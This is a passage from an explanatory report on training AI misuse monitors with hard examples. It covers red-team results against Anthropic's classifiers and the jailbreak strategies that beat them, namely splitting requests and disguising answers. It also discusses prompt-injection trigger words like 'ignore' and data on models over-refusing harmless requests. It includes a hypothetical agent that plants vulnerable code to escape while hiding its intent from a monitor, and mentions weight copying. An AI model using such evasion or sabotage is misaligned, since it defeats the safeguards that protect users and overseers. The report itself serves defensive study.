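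The better-known figure, a 0.38 percentage point increase in refusals, comes from classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. It amounts to 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, which Anthropic describes as not statistically significant. Refusals rose more on questions about chemistry.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a system guarded by chemical-weapons classifiers for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, and for five days nobody got through all eight questions. By the end, four participants had done so, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that an automatic grader gave participants faster feedback than a real attacker would get, and that the company did not repair the classifiers during the week.

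### What the classifiers could not see

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe two general weaknesses that further red-teaming revealed. Attackers could split a harmful request into pieces that each looked innocent, or get the model to word its answer so that it seemed harmless to anyone who had not read the prompt. Sharma and colleagues had foreseen the second problem and trained the prompt classifier to block requests for coded answers, but attackers still found ways past this kind of system.

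Adding the missed answers to the training data could not have fixed the answer classifier. A classifier that reads only the answer must give the same text the same score, even if that text is harmless after one prompt and dangerous after another. The nerve-agent question posed a similar problem, because ten attackers and 90 students had asked it in identical words. In that case the missing information was in the users' heads, but for the answer classifier it was in the prompt, which the developers could show to the classifier.

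The exchange classifier built by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues reads the prompt first, then checks each stretch of the answer together with everything before it. They took the kind of classifier they already used on prompts and kept running it through the answer, without developing any special training for it. The new design gave the classifier more information, much as richer features had done for pedestrian detectors.

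Any improvement could have come from this extra information or from the classifier's size, because the exchange classifier was a larger model than the old answer classifier. It also increased the compute needed to run the safeguards by about 50%.

### What the red-team counts can show

Red-teamers attacked a rebuilt version of the old system and three newer ones. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions, each in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

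| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The intervals in the last column assume that discoveries follow a Poisson process, meaning that they happen independently at a constant average rate. For the exchange classifier, the upper limit is the discovery rate that would have given red-teamers a 2.5% chance of finding two or fewer vulnerabilities. That rate is 7.2 expected discoveries in 226,000 queries, or 0.032 per thousand. The lower limit is the rate that would have given them a 2.5% chance of finding two or more.

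Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the exchange classifier cut successful attacks by more than half. That is the best single estimate, but the old system's interval lies almost entirely inside the exchange classifier's, so the data are consistent with either a large improvement or none.

The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, or 24.5%. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, each of the 15 discoveries had a 24.5% chance of being made against it, and two or fewer would have been made against it about 25% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that the systems differ in vulnerability.

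The case for improvement is stronger if we pool the three newer systems, all of which judge whole exchanges. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old one. If all the systems were equally vulnerable, a split at least this favourable to the newer ones would happen about 4.5% of the time. We should still be cautious about that figure, because the three newer systems have different designs.

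The intervals understate the uncertainty. One person may send thousands of queries to refine a single idea, so discoveries aren't independent. The systems also guarded different Claude models. Before testing the two-stage system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, showed red-teamers sample questions with their marking schemes, and raised the top reward to $35,000. Better information and more money should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, in which case the later systems improved more than the counts show. The new questions could have made vulnerabilities either easier or harder to find.

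Discovery times are inconclusive. Four of the 13 strategies used against the old system got it to answer all eight questions, and red-teamers estimated that each took 27 hours to find on average. Only one strategy did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find. High-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage system took an average of 33 hours to find, less than for the exchange classifier. The final system's only high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, out of about 1,700 hours of testing. Averages based on one or two discoveries can vary widely.

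No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts working outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A discovery rate depends on who is searching as well as on the system, so this result matters more than the second decimal place in the table. Anthropic has also given classifier scores to government testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that such sustained work uncovers more complex weaknesses than single evaluations.

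### A cheap first stage

Running the exchange classifier on all traffic took a lot of compute, so in the two-stage system a smaller classifier checks every exchange and sends about 10% of them to a second classifier roughly three times its size. For every 100 exchanges, the first stage uses about as much compute as 33 runs of the larger classifier, and the second stage adds 10 runs, for a total of 43 instead of 100.

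The Viola-Jones cascade saved time in the same way, by using a quick first stage to reject most of the background. In both designs, later stages never check what the first stage classifies as harmless or as background. If the first stage catches 99% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those it receives, the system catches 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94%.

For a face detector, that loss is roughly the same from one batch of photographs to the next. An attacker can make a monitor's loss much larger by repeatedly using a style of prompt that the first stage misses. If the first stage catches only 10% of prompts in that style, the whole system catches at most 10%, however good the second stage is. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the first threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks in their own red-teaming collection. They had little alternative, but this setting guarantees little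 about attacks outside that collection.

The attacker also has to maintain the disguise through the entire answer, because the first stage keeps scoring while the model writes and a single high score triggers the second stage.

In the final system, the first stage is a probe, which costs almost nothing because it reads activations that the model computes anyway. Anthropic argues that attackers will find it harder to manipulate a model's activations than its answers. The probe's mistakes also overlap less with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers' mistakes overlap with each other. The second stage therefore combines both scores:

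final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Rowley and colleagues had combined two face detectors for a similar reason. Here the probe influences both whether the exchange reaches the second stage and the verdict that follows. For each point an attacker takes off the probe's score, the classifier's score has to be about 1.2 points higher to compensate.

The probe's training contains something close to hard negative mining. Labels apply to whole exchanges, although a harmful exchange may begin with several innocent sentences. Let *z_t* be the probe's score at token *t*, averaged over the last 16 tokens. The training loss at that token gets the weight

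*w_t* = exp(*z_t*) / Σ exp(*z_s*),

where the sum runs over all the scored tokens *s* in the exchange. Suppose a harmless exchange has 99 tokens with a score of −4 and one with a score of +2. That one token gets about 80% of the weight, so training concentrates on the place where the probe is about to raise a false alarm. In a harmful exchange, the innocent opening gets very little weight once the probe scores a later passage highly, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless without much penalty. When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues removed both the weighting and the averaging, more attacks succeeded than with either or both in place.

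### Where the fall in refusals came from

The final system flagged 0.05% of traffic during a month in which it scored live conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic compares this with 0.38% for the first version and calls it an 87% drop. Most of the drop came before the exchange classifier was introduced. The rebuilt old system, which still had separate prompt and answer classifiers, refused 0.073% of production traffic. The exchange classifier refused 0.038% and the two-stage system 0.036%, both slightly less than the final system.

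Different thresholds probably explain much of the early fall in refusals. Sharma and colleagues allowed their system to flag up to 5% of single-message conversations from WildChat, while Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the rebuilt system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The two versions also covered different subjects and ran on different traffic, and the 0.38% was an uncertain estimate. Comparing the rebuilt system with the final one is fairer, and shows that refusals fell by about a third while the extra computation fell by more than 96%.

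### What a disguise costs the attacker

Attackers get worse answers when they use disguises. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when asked plainly. Under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer, its score fell to 32.3% and 49%.

The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The model kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing under the first attack and about half under the second. A novice could do little with the model under the first attack, but might still find it useful under the second. Answering multiple-choice questions is also much less demanding than writing a long set of instructions, where one wrong step can ruin the result.

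*Trojan-Speak* (2026) reports that an attacker who can fine-tune the guarded model can evade the classifiers while keeping most of the model's ability. Some business customers have fine-tuning access, though ordinary chatbot users do not.

### Tests during 2026

In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported the first automated attack known to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers, and Anthropic confirmed this. The paper advised developers to look for suspicious patterns across many interactions, which is consistent with Greenblatt and Shlegeris's view that operators should limit how many tries an attacker gets.

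Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June with classifiers that flag requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, an older Claude model answers instead. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that this happens in under 5% of sessions on average. That rate is not directly comparable with the 0.05% rate per query, because a session can contain many queries. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, a session of 100 queries would have a 4.9% chance of at least one. Fable 5's classifiers also cover more subjects, and Anthropic deliberately made the cybersecurity ones stricter.

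A public bounty for Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work. It produced no universal jailbreaks, only two that worked on particular, simpler tasks, according to SC Media's *Mythos level Fable model released to public*. The old system might also have produced no universal jailbreak in that many attempts. In 695,000 queries against it, red-teamers had found four strategies that answered every question. At that rate, 100,000 attempts would turn up none about 56% of the time.

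People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have found one shortly after the launch, and that Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. The disagreement arises partly because Anthropic sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a safety margin. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may obtain only material that falls within this margin, which Anthropic considers a minor jailbreak.

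Researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic says less capable models could do the same. The US government still imposed export controls on June 12 after learning of the researchers' report, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users until July 1.

Anthropic responded by training its classifier on the attack it had missed. The retrained classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and judged both extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure applies only to the technique Anthropic targeted, so it is not an estimate of recall on the next technique.

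The biology classifiers needed the opposite correction. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they blocked almost all biology questions at launch. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the constitution, generated new training data from it and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the number of biology questions passed to an older model fell by about 85% in the company's tests. That figure counts flags on both students and attackers, so it doesn't show whether the classifier now misses more attacks.

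## Do mined examples distort the classifier?

When Anthropic retrained Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier on an attack it had missed, the classifier also began to flag more harmless coding requests. Side effects like this are hard to avoid because hard examples are far from typical. Many are mislabeled, and some kinds of training fail if they use only the hardest ones. Attacks also tend to share a few telltale words, which a classifier can learn to flag wherever they appear, and a model trained mostly on attacks may start refusing harmless requests.

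### Wrong labels

The best measurements of wrong labels come from text retrieval, the task of finding passages that answer a question. Developers train a retriever on questions, each paired with a passage that answers it (the positive) and several that don't (the negatives). To collect hard negatives, they run a half-trained retriever and take the passages it ranks highest, leaving out any that people have marked as answers.

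But people have read very few of the passages. MS MARCO, a widely used collection, has 8.8 million passages and only about 1.1 marked answers per question. For *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) checked the top-ranked unmarked passages for 100 questions by hand and found that about 70% were answers or highly relevant. When one question asked for the name of the test for a ruptured Achilles tendon, the top-ranked "negative" gave the correct answer, the Thompson test.

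Training on these passages made retrieval worse. Qu and colleagues scored each question by the position of the first correct passage (1 for first place, ½ for second, and so on), then averaged the scores and multiplied by 100. Their retriever scored 33.3 when trained with random negatives and 26.0 with hard ones. When a slower, more accurate model first removed likely answers from the hard negatives, the score rose to 36.4.

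Some retrievers are less sensitive. *Condenser* (2021) reports a decent gain from unfiltered hard negatives. An ordinary retriever also improved when trained on negatives mined by the stronger Condenser retriever, so the damage may depend on which model mines the negatives.

Mining can turn a small share of wrong labels into a large one. Suppose a developer has 100,000 examples labeled negative, and 1,000 of them, or 1%, are actually positive. A decent classifier will flag most of those 1,000 because they resemble other positives. Say it flags 900 of them, along with 1,100 of the 99,000 true negatives. Mining collects all 2,000 flagged examples, and 45% of them have the wrong label.

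This gets worse as the classifier improves, because it raises fewer real false alarms while still flagging the mislabelled cases:

| True negatives flagged | Mislabelled cases flagged | Share of the mined set that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 900 | 45% |
| 500 | 900 | 64% |
| 100 | 900 | 90% |

The same thing would happen to a company that treated all its traffic as harmless and mined everything its monitor flagged. Every attack the monitor caught would be labeled harmless, so the company would be training the monitor to let those attacks through. The share of wrong labels in the mined set would equal the monitor's precision. In the imagined service with 10 million exchanges a day, about half the labels would be wrong once the false-alarm rate fell to nine per million.

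Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, used language models to look for such mistakes in seven retrieval datasets. GPT-4o-mini searched the negatives for possible answers, and GPT-4o, a more expensive model, checked what it found. They left one dataset unrepaired because its task didn't suit the method. In the other six, the share of questions with at least one wrong negative ranged from about 3% to more than half. The highest share was in MS MARCO, where the paper reports 56% but its counts give 67%. The share of individual negatives with wrong labels is much lower, since each MS MARCO question had about 25 negatives.

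They then compared three repairs on seven test collections that the retriever had not trained on. The score was 0.425 with no repair and 0.423 after they discarded every affected question. Deleting only the wrong negatives raised it to 0.431, and relabelling them as answers raised it to 0.445. With a larger retriever, deletion made the score slightly worse, while relabelling still helped. A mislabelled hard negative is a real positive that the training data lacked, so deleting it loses a useful example. Likewise, if the developers of a misuse monitor find a real attack among the examples labelled as false alarms, they should relabel it as an attack and keep it in the training data.

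The model that corrects the labels also makes mistakes. Thakur and colleagues had people judge 670 of the doubtful pairs and measured how well each model agreed with them, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o scored 0.39 and GPT-4o-mini 0.32. One question asked which of two named magazines was about food, and GPT-4o accepted passages about other food magazines.

*ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) handles doubtful cases more cautiously. A language model extracts the part of each passage that might answer the question and ranks these extracts. A negative that ranks above the marked answer is relabelled as a positive. One that ranks below it but still contains part of an answer is removed from the training set, and only passages with no answer stay as negatives. Combining relabelling and removal worked better than either alone. For a similar reason, Sharma and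 colleagues advise keeping harmless training queries away from the boundary with harmful ones.

### Collapse on the hardest cases

Even correctly labelled hard examples can ruin some kinds of training. The best-known case is FaceNet, a Google system for telling whether two photographs show the same person. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) trained its network to turn each photograph *x* into a list of 128 numbers, *f*(*x*), so that the lists for photographs of the same person would be close together.

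Each training step uses three photographs: an anchor *a*, another photograph *p* of the same person, and a photograph *n* of someone else. Here *p* is the positive and *n* the negative. The triplet loss is

max(0, ‖*f*(*a*) − *f*(*p*)‖² − ‖*f*(*a*) − *f*(*n*)‖² + *α*).

The loss is zero only if the stranger's photograph is farther from the anchor than the matching photograph by at least the margin *α*, which Schroff and colleagues set to 0.2.

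The hardest negative is the photograph of a different person that lies closest to the anchor. Suppose its squared distance from the anchor is 0.5, while the matching photograph is at 0.8. With a margin of 0.2, the loss is 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.5. The network could reduce this loss by learning to tell the two people apart, or by giving every photograph the same 128 numbers. Identical numbers would make both distances zero and lower the loss to 0.2, but the network could no longer recognise anyone. Schroff and colleagues found that using the hardest negatives could cause this kind of collapse early in training.

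They used "semi-hard" negatives instead. These are farther from the anchor than the matching photograph is, but by less than the margin. If the matching photograph is at a distance of 0.8 and the stranger's is at 0.9, the loss is 0.1, and a collapse would raise it to 0.2. Every semi-hard triplet has a loss below 0.2, so a collapse would raise the loss on all of them.

Schroff and colleagues also looked for hard cases only within batches of about 1,800 photographs, partly because mislabelled and badly taken photographs would dominate the hardest cases in the full collection. In text retrieval, too, choosing moderately hard negatives partly protects against wrong labels. The survey *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) describes a method called SimANS that picks negatives ranked close to the known answer. These are less likely than the top-ranked passages to be correct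 answers that were not labelled as such.

The hardest negatives don't always cause collapse. *Mathematical Justification of Hard Negative Mining via Isometric Approximation Theorem* (2022) contrasts FaceNet with later work by Hermans and colleagues, who used batches of 72 and got their best results from the hardest cases. Larger batches are more likely to contain extreme cases. If one stranger in 1,000 looks more like the anchor than the matching photograph does, a batch of 72 has about a 7% chance of including one, and a batch of 1,800 about 83%.

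Avoiding the hardest negatives also has a drawback, because they are the cases the network gets wrong. In *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful*, Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues (2020) explained why these negatives make triplet training fail and found that a simple change to the loss allows training on them.

Collapse is probably a smaller danger for AI monitors than wrong labels. Most monitors learn to score one text at a time, and a monitor that gave every text the same score would do badly on a training set with plenty of both attacks and harmless requests.

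A triplet loss can also work well on language models. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) used one to retrain a model so that its activations on harmful text moved away from those on harmless text. The "hard negatives" were harmful cases whose activations resembled harmless ones, which makes them more like missed attacks. A small attacking network inserted between two of the model's layers generated them. On Llama 3 8B, attacks that tamper with the model's input activations succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 29% under earlier defences of this type, and the model kept its general ability. The training also held the activations on harmless text close to their original values, which probably helped prevent a collapse.

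### Trigger words

A prompt injection is text intended to make an AI system disregard its instructions, such as a command hidden in a web page that the system reads. Many injections contain the word "ignore", so a classifier trained on them can score well by flagging that word. But this shortcut also flags harmless text, such as a programmer's question about whether it is safe to ignore a warning.

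Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test for this shortcut called NotInject. They compared word frequencies in attacks and harmless prompts, had a language model and three people with security expertise refine the list, and ended up with 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless prompts containing one, two or three of these words. Li and Liu also measured how many real attacks each guard model caught:

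| Guard | NotInject prompts passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.9% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 5.3% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 5.6% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 56.6% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 87.6% | 53.2% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 99.7% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o, asked to classify | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 87.3% | 77.4% |

The three guards that caught more than 90% of attacks flagged nearly every harmless prompt with a trigger word in it.

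Mining both caused and fixed the problem in Li and Liu's own classifier, InjecGuard. The first version passed 75.2% of NotInject and caught 70.2% of attacks. Li and Liu noticed that their data contained few attacks in formats such as emails and spreadsheets, so they generated 435 training examples to fill the gap, less than 1% of the training set. With these examples added, the classifier caught 76.0% of attacks but passed only 64.3% of NotInject.

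Li and Liu fixed this with a form of hard negative mining. They fed the classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so every flag was a mistake, just as every detection in a photograph without faces had been. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless texts using the flagged tokens, and Li and Liu added these to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch. It then passed 87.3% of the texts in NotInject and also caught slightly more attacks. When they instead trained the existing classifier further on the same texts, it passed only 68.1%, so the shortcut was hard to remove once learned.

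The harmless test prompts were rather similar to the harmless prompts added in training, since GPT-4o-mini had written both sets around suspicious words. Shire and Kim (2026) checked in *PIDS-Bench* whether such improvements carry over to harmless text from elsewhere. They trained detectors with added hard negatives and tested them on two kinds of harmless prompt that resembled attacks. The added examples nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts prepared for the benchmark. False alarms largely remained on security-related prompts from public collections, and adding more hard negatives of the same kind didn't help.

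One detector had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) above 0.98 on ordinary test data, yet flagged about a third of the public prompts. Shire and Kim tried every threshold, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of those prompts. They chose the prompts to be difficult, so real traffic should produce far fewer false alarms. Mining hard negatives from public collections seems the obvious thing to try, but they did not test whether it would solve the problem.

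Training on hard negatives can also replace one shortcut with a narrower one. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) compares StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that train a language model itself to resist injections. The StruQ model refused about 70% of 61 harmless texts with trigger words, including documentation on how to ignore whitespace when comparing files. SecAlign's training had included harmless security documents marked as safe. Its models refused only 3% to 7% of everyday texts with trigger words, but 45% to 65% of security texts with trigger words. They had apparently learned to refuse texts that combined a trigger word with a security topic.

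Models can use a text's position as a shortcut, as well as its words. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. A Llama 3 model trained with StruQ refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. The original model refused them 0.5% and 4% of the time. Injections usually come late in a prompt, so the trained model had learned to treat whatever came last as a likely attack.

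A different training objective may help more than extra examples. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model that hides some of a text's words and predicts them twice, once with the text labeled safe and once with it labeled unsafe. The label that gives the better predictions becomes the verdict. Because every word contributes to the verdict, a single alarming word is less likely to decide it. This guard flagged nothing in NotInject, while three other recent guards flagged more prompts as the number of trigger words rose. It still wrongly flagged about 12% of PHTest, a set of harmless questions such as how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard, a popular guard model, flagged 23%. Llama Guard 3 flagged 5%, but had a lower average F1 score on the tests that included harmful text.

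### Refusing too much

The trigger-word experiments mostly concern misclassified harmless text. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, studied what happens when developers mine attacks instead. They trained language models to refuse harmful requests, so their results apply only indirectly to separate monitors.

Gupta and colleagues gave two Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters, 5,000 harmful prompts disguised as role-play or hypothetical questions. Each model answered every prompt 64 times, and three guard models voted on whether each answer was harmful. The more often a prompt drew harmful answers, the harder it was rated. The researchers took the prompts that drew harmful answers sometimes but not always, and trained each model on the hardest half, using one of its own safe answers as the target. For comparison, they also trained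 on a random half. In other versions, they added an equal number of harmless prompts written in the same style as the attacks.

| Model and training data | Attacks that succeeded | Attack-like harmless prompts refused | Ordinary harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| 8B, hardest attacks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| 8B, random attacks | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
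| 8B, hardest attacks and harmless look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| 8B, random attacks and harmless look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| 3B, original | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| 3B, hardest attacks | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| 3B, random attacks | 0.9% | 91.4% | 43.5% |
| 3B, hardest attacks and harmless look-alikes | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
| 3B, random attacks and harmless look-alikes | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

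Training only on attacks nearly eliminated successful attacks, but it also made the smaller model refuse about half of ordinary harmless prompts. The same amount of training on ordinary harmless prompts had a much smaller effect, so the attacks caused the refusals. Randomly chosen attacks did almost as much damage as the hardest ones, so choosing the hardest was not the main reason. The models had seen hundreds of role-play prompts that called for a refusal and none that called for an answer.

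Adding the look-alikes undid much of the damage but made the models somewhat less safe, and both still refused far more than they had originally. The choice of attacks mattered more once the look-alikes were added. Using the hardest half of the attacks led to fewer successful attacks than using a random half, but more refusals of attack-like prompts. The hardest half may have made the models more cautious without making them better at telling attacks from harmless requests.

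The developer of a separate monitor could raise its threshold after retraining, which isn't possible with a model's own refusals. But this would lose some of the recall gained from mining, so the monitor would need to train on harmless look-alikes too. In the experiment, the same three guard models chose the training attacks and scored the final results, so any harm that all three overlook would be missing from both. A monitor trained and tested this way would have the same weakness.

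### When nobody can settle the label

People can usually tell whether answering a request for a nerve-agent recipe would be harmful. But when an AI system misbehaves, the correct label may depend on what the system intended. Researchers at UK AISI argue that this makes it very hard to red-team a classifier for "intentionally misaligned" behaviour, meaning actions a model takes despite knowing they break its developer's rules.

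In their example, an AI agent writing code for a company uses a function that doesn't check database commands for malicious content, and writes in its private notes that this is a great opportunity to escape. The vulnerable code goes into use. Anyone would label this as misaligned. A red team trying to get the same behaviour past the classifier would naturally start by deleting the note, but what remains looks exactly like an ordinary programming mistake. The classifier lets it pass, and nobody can tell whether the classifier was wrong.

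Hard-example mining needs a correct label for each case that gets past the classifier. With monitors of AI agents, searching for such cases turns up ones with no clear label, because the same record could come from an agent that made a mistake or from one that sabotaged the work. Labeling records by the tested agent's intent doesn't help much, because a red team typically produces them with a mixture of human instructions, software and a model that is only trying to be helpful.

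They propose defining the target by its consequences instead. A sandbox, an isolated test environment, can record whether an agent copied the model's weights to an outside server, regardless of what the agent wrote in its notes. A red team can then look for cases where the copying succeeded and the monitor didn't flag it. Each one is a clear missed attack that developers can use for training. Anthropic's classifier for attempts to break out of the test environment is closer to this approach. The UK AISI researchers still favour running classifiers for intentional misalignment, because the clear cases these classifiers catch are useful evidence about how current models behave. But the researchers don't think anyone can reliably estimate how much such classifiers miss.

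### Tests that reveal the damage

To find out whether mining has distorted a monitor, developers need to compare it before and after retraining on three kinds of data.

**Ordinary traffic** shows how often the monitor flags harmless conversations. Developers should set this traffic aside before mining starts and never train on it, because a monitor will do well on conversations it was trained on. People also have to read the flagged conversations, since a few may be real attacks. The sample must be large. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, 10,000 exchanges would produce about five false alarms, but chance alone could make that one or ten, so a doubling of the rate might go unnoticed. With 200,000 exchanges, a doubling would raise the number of false alarms from about 100 to about 200, which is hard to miss.

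**Harmless near-misses** reveal shortcuts that ordinary traffic triggers too rarely to measure. Shire and Kim's results suggest that these near-misses should come from a different source than the mined examples. Matched pairs are especially informative. Li, Yu and colleagues inserted either a trigger word such as "override" or an unrelated technical term into copies of the same harmless prompts. A single trigger word raised false refusals by up to 50%, while the technical terms had no such effect, so the increase came from the trigger word rather than the clumsy insertion.

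Testing the monitor on attacks withheld from mining shows whether a drop in false alarms came with lower recall. It would also expose a mined set with many mislabelled attacks, because the monitor would start to miss similar ones. Developers should withhold whole families of attacks, since the tests of transfer to new attacks showed that variations on the training attacks are too easy to detect.

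All three tests have to use the same threshold. LlamaGuard3 scores very well on NotInject but caught only 28% of attacks. Developers should also repeat the training several times. When Shire and Kim trained one detector with five random seeds, the threshold that worked best on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. With that much variation, a difference between one training run before mining and one after could easily be due to chance rather than the mined examples.

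## Who gains over repeated rounds of attack and retraining?

A developer who retrains a monitor with clean labels and plenty of harmless look-alikes may still have dealt only with the attacks seen so far. Attackers then change their methods, and the developer retrains again. Two pieces of theory describe when this cycle stabilizes, and the history of email spam and malicious software shows what has happened in practice over more than twenty years.

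### Retraining on data that reacts

A bank that judges a loan applicant risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative because acting on them changes the outcome they were meant to predict. A spam filter has a similar effect, because spammers rewrite the messages it blocks. The usual response is to retrain on the newest data, and the paper gives conditions under which repeated retraining settles on a stable model.

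Let *θ* stand for the classifier's parameters and *D*(*θ*) for the data that arrives once the classifier is in use. Each round of retraining picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous classifier provoked:

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = the *θ* that minimises the average loss on *D*(*θ*ₜ).

A classifier is stable if retraining on the data it provokes produces the same classifier again. Whether retraining gets there depends on the sensitivity of the data, the smallest number *e* for which

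distance between *D*(*θ*) and *D*(*θ*′) ≤ *e* × ‖*θ* − *θ*′‖

for every pair of classifiers. The distance here is the "earth mover's distance". If each set of data were a pile of sand, it would be the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, counting the amount of sand times how far it travels. A low *e* means that a small change to the classifier provokes only a small change in the data.

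Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable classifier if *e* < *γ*/*β*. Here *γ* measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and *β* limits how fast the loss's slope can change as the parameters or the data change. For squared error the two constants are equal, so the condition is *e* < 1.

Imagine a filter that learns one number, the average amount of harmless-looking text that spammers add to a message, in hundreds of words. Spammers add 100 words whatever the filter does, plus *e* words for each word it has learned to expect. Retraining sets the number to the new average, so

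next value = 1 + *e* × last value.

| Retraining | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3rd | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| 4th | 1.875 | 5.37 |
| 10th | 1.998 | 25.96 |
| Limit | 2 | none |

At *e* = 0.5, each change is half the size of the one before, and the filter settles at 200 words of padding. At *e* = 1.2, each change is 20% larger than the one before, and by the tenth round the filter is set for about 2,600 words. Real spammers would stop well before that, because readers wouldn't find the advertisement.

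Retraining can also cycle without ever settling. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the correct value is 1 whenever the classifier's estimate is below one half, and 0 otherwise. This could represent attackers who all use a disguise until the monitor predicts it, then all drop it. Each retraining flips the estimate, so it alternates between 1 and 0 forever. No finite *e* describes these attackers, because a tiny change in the monitor's estimate near one half can reverse what all of them do.

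Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, later proved that retraining settles in more cases if it also uses data from earlier rounds. Suppose the spammers in the example instead do less of whatever the filter expects, so that each value is 2.2 − 1.2 × the previous one. Starting from 1.1, the values go 0.88, 1.14, 0.83 and swing ever more widely around 1. If the developer trains on the last two rounds together, the values go 0.88, 1.01, 1.06, 0.95 and settle at 1. Training on old data dampens such swings, but it would not stop the runaway growth in the table.

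It also helps if some of the data does not change in response to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) multiplies the sensitivity by the share of data that does. If half the spam in the table came from people who ignored the filter and always added 100 words, an *e* of 1.2 would act like 0.6, and the filter would settle at 250 words. Nearly all the users of a chatbot ignore its monitor, so the monitor may settle only because attackers are too few to influence its training, and it could be stable while missing most of them. Training on equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests gives the attackers much more influence.

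The original theorem doesn't cover neural networks, whose loss has many local minima instead of one. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) gives the first guarantees for problems of that kind, using different assumptions about how the data changes in response to the model. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that repeated retraining isn't guaranteed to converge if any of the original assumptions fails. It may still converge without that guarantee.

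Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same classifier leads to the same data whenever it is used, an assumption that is especially doubtful for attackers. People who attack AI systems learn from one another and get better tools, so a monitor that returned to service unchanged after a year would probably face different attacks.

Even when retraining converges, the stable classifier may not be the best one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the stable forecast has an average squared error of 0.1875. A more extreme forecast makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict, which lowers the error to 0.1833. The gap is small, and they prove that it stays small when the sensitivity is low. The more serious problem for a monitor is that stability does not guarantee any minimum recall.

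### The best case for mining against an opponent

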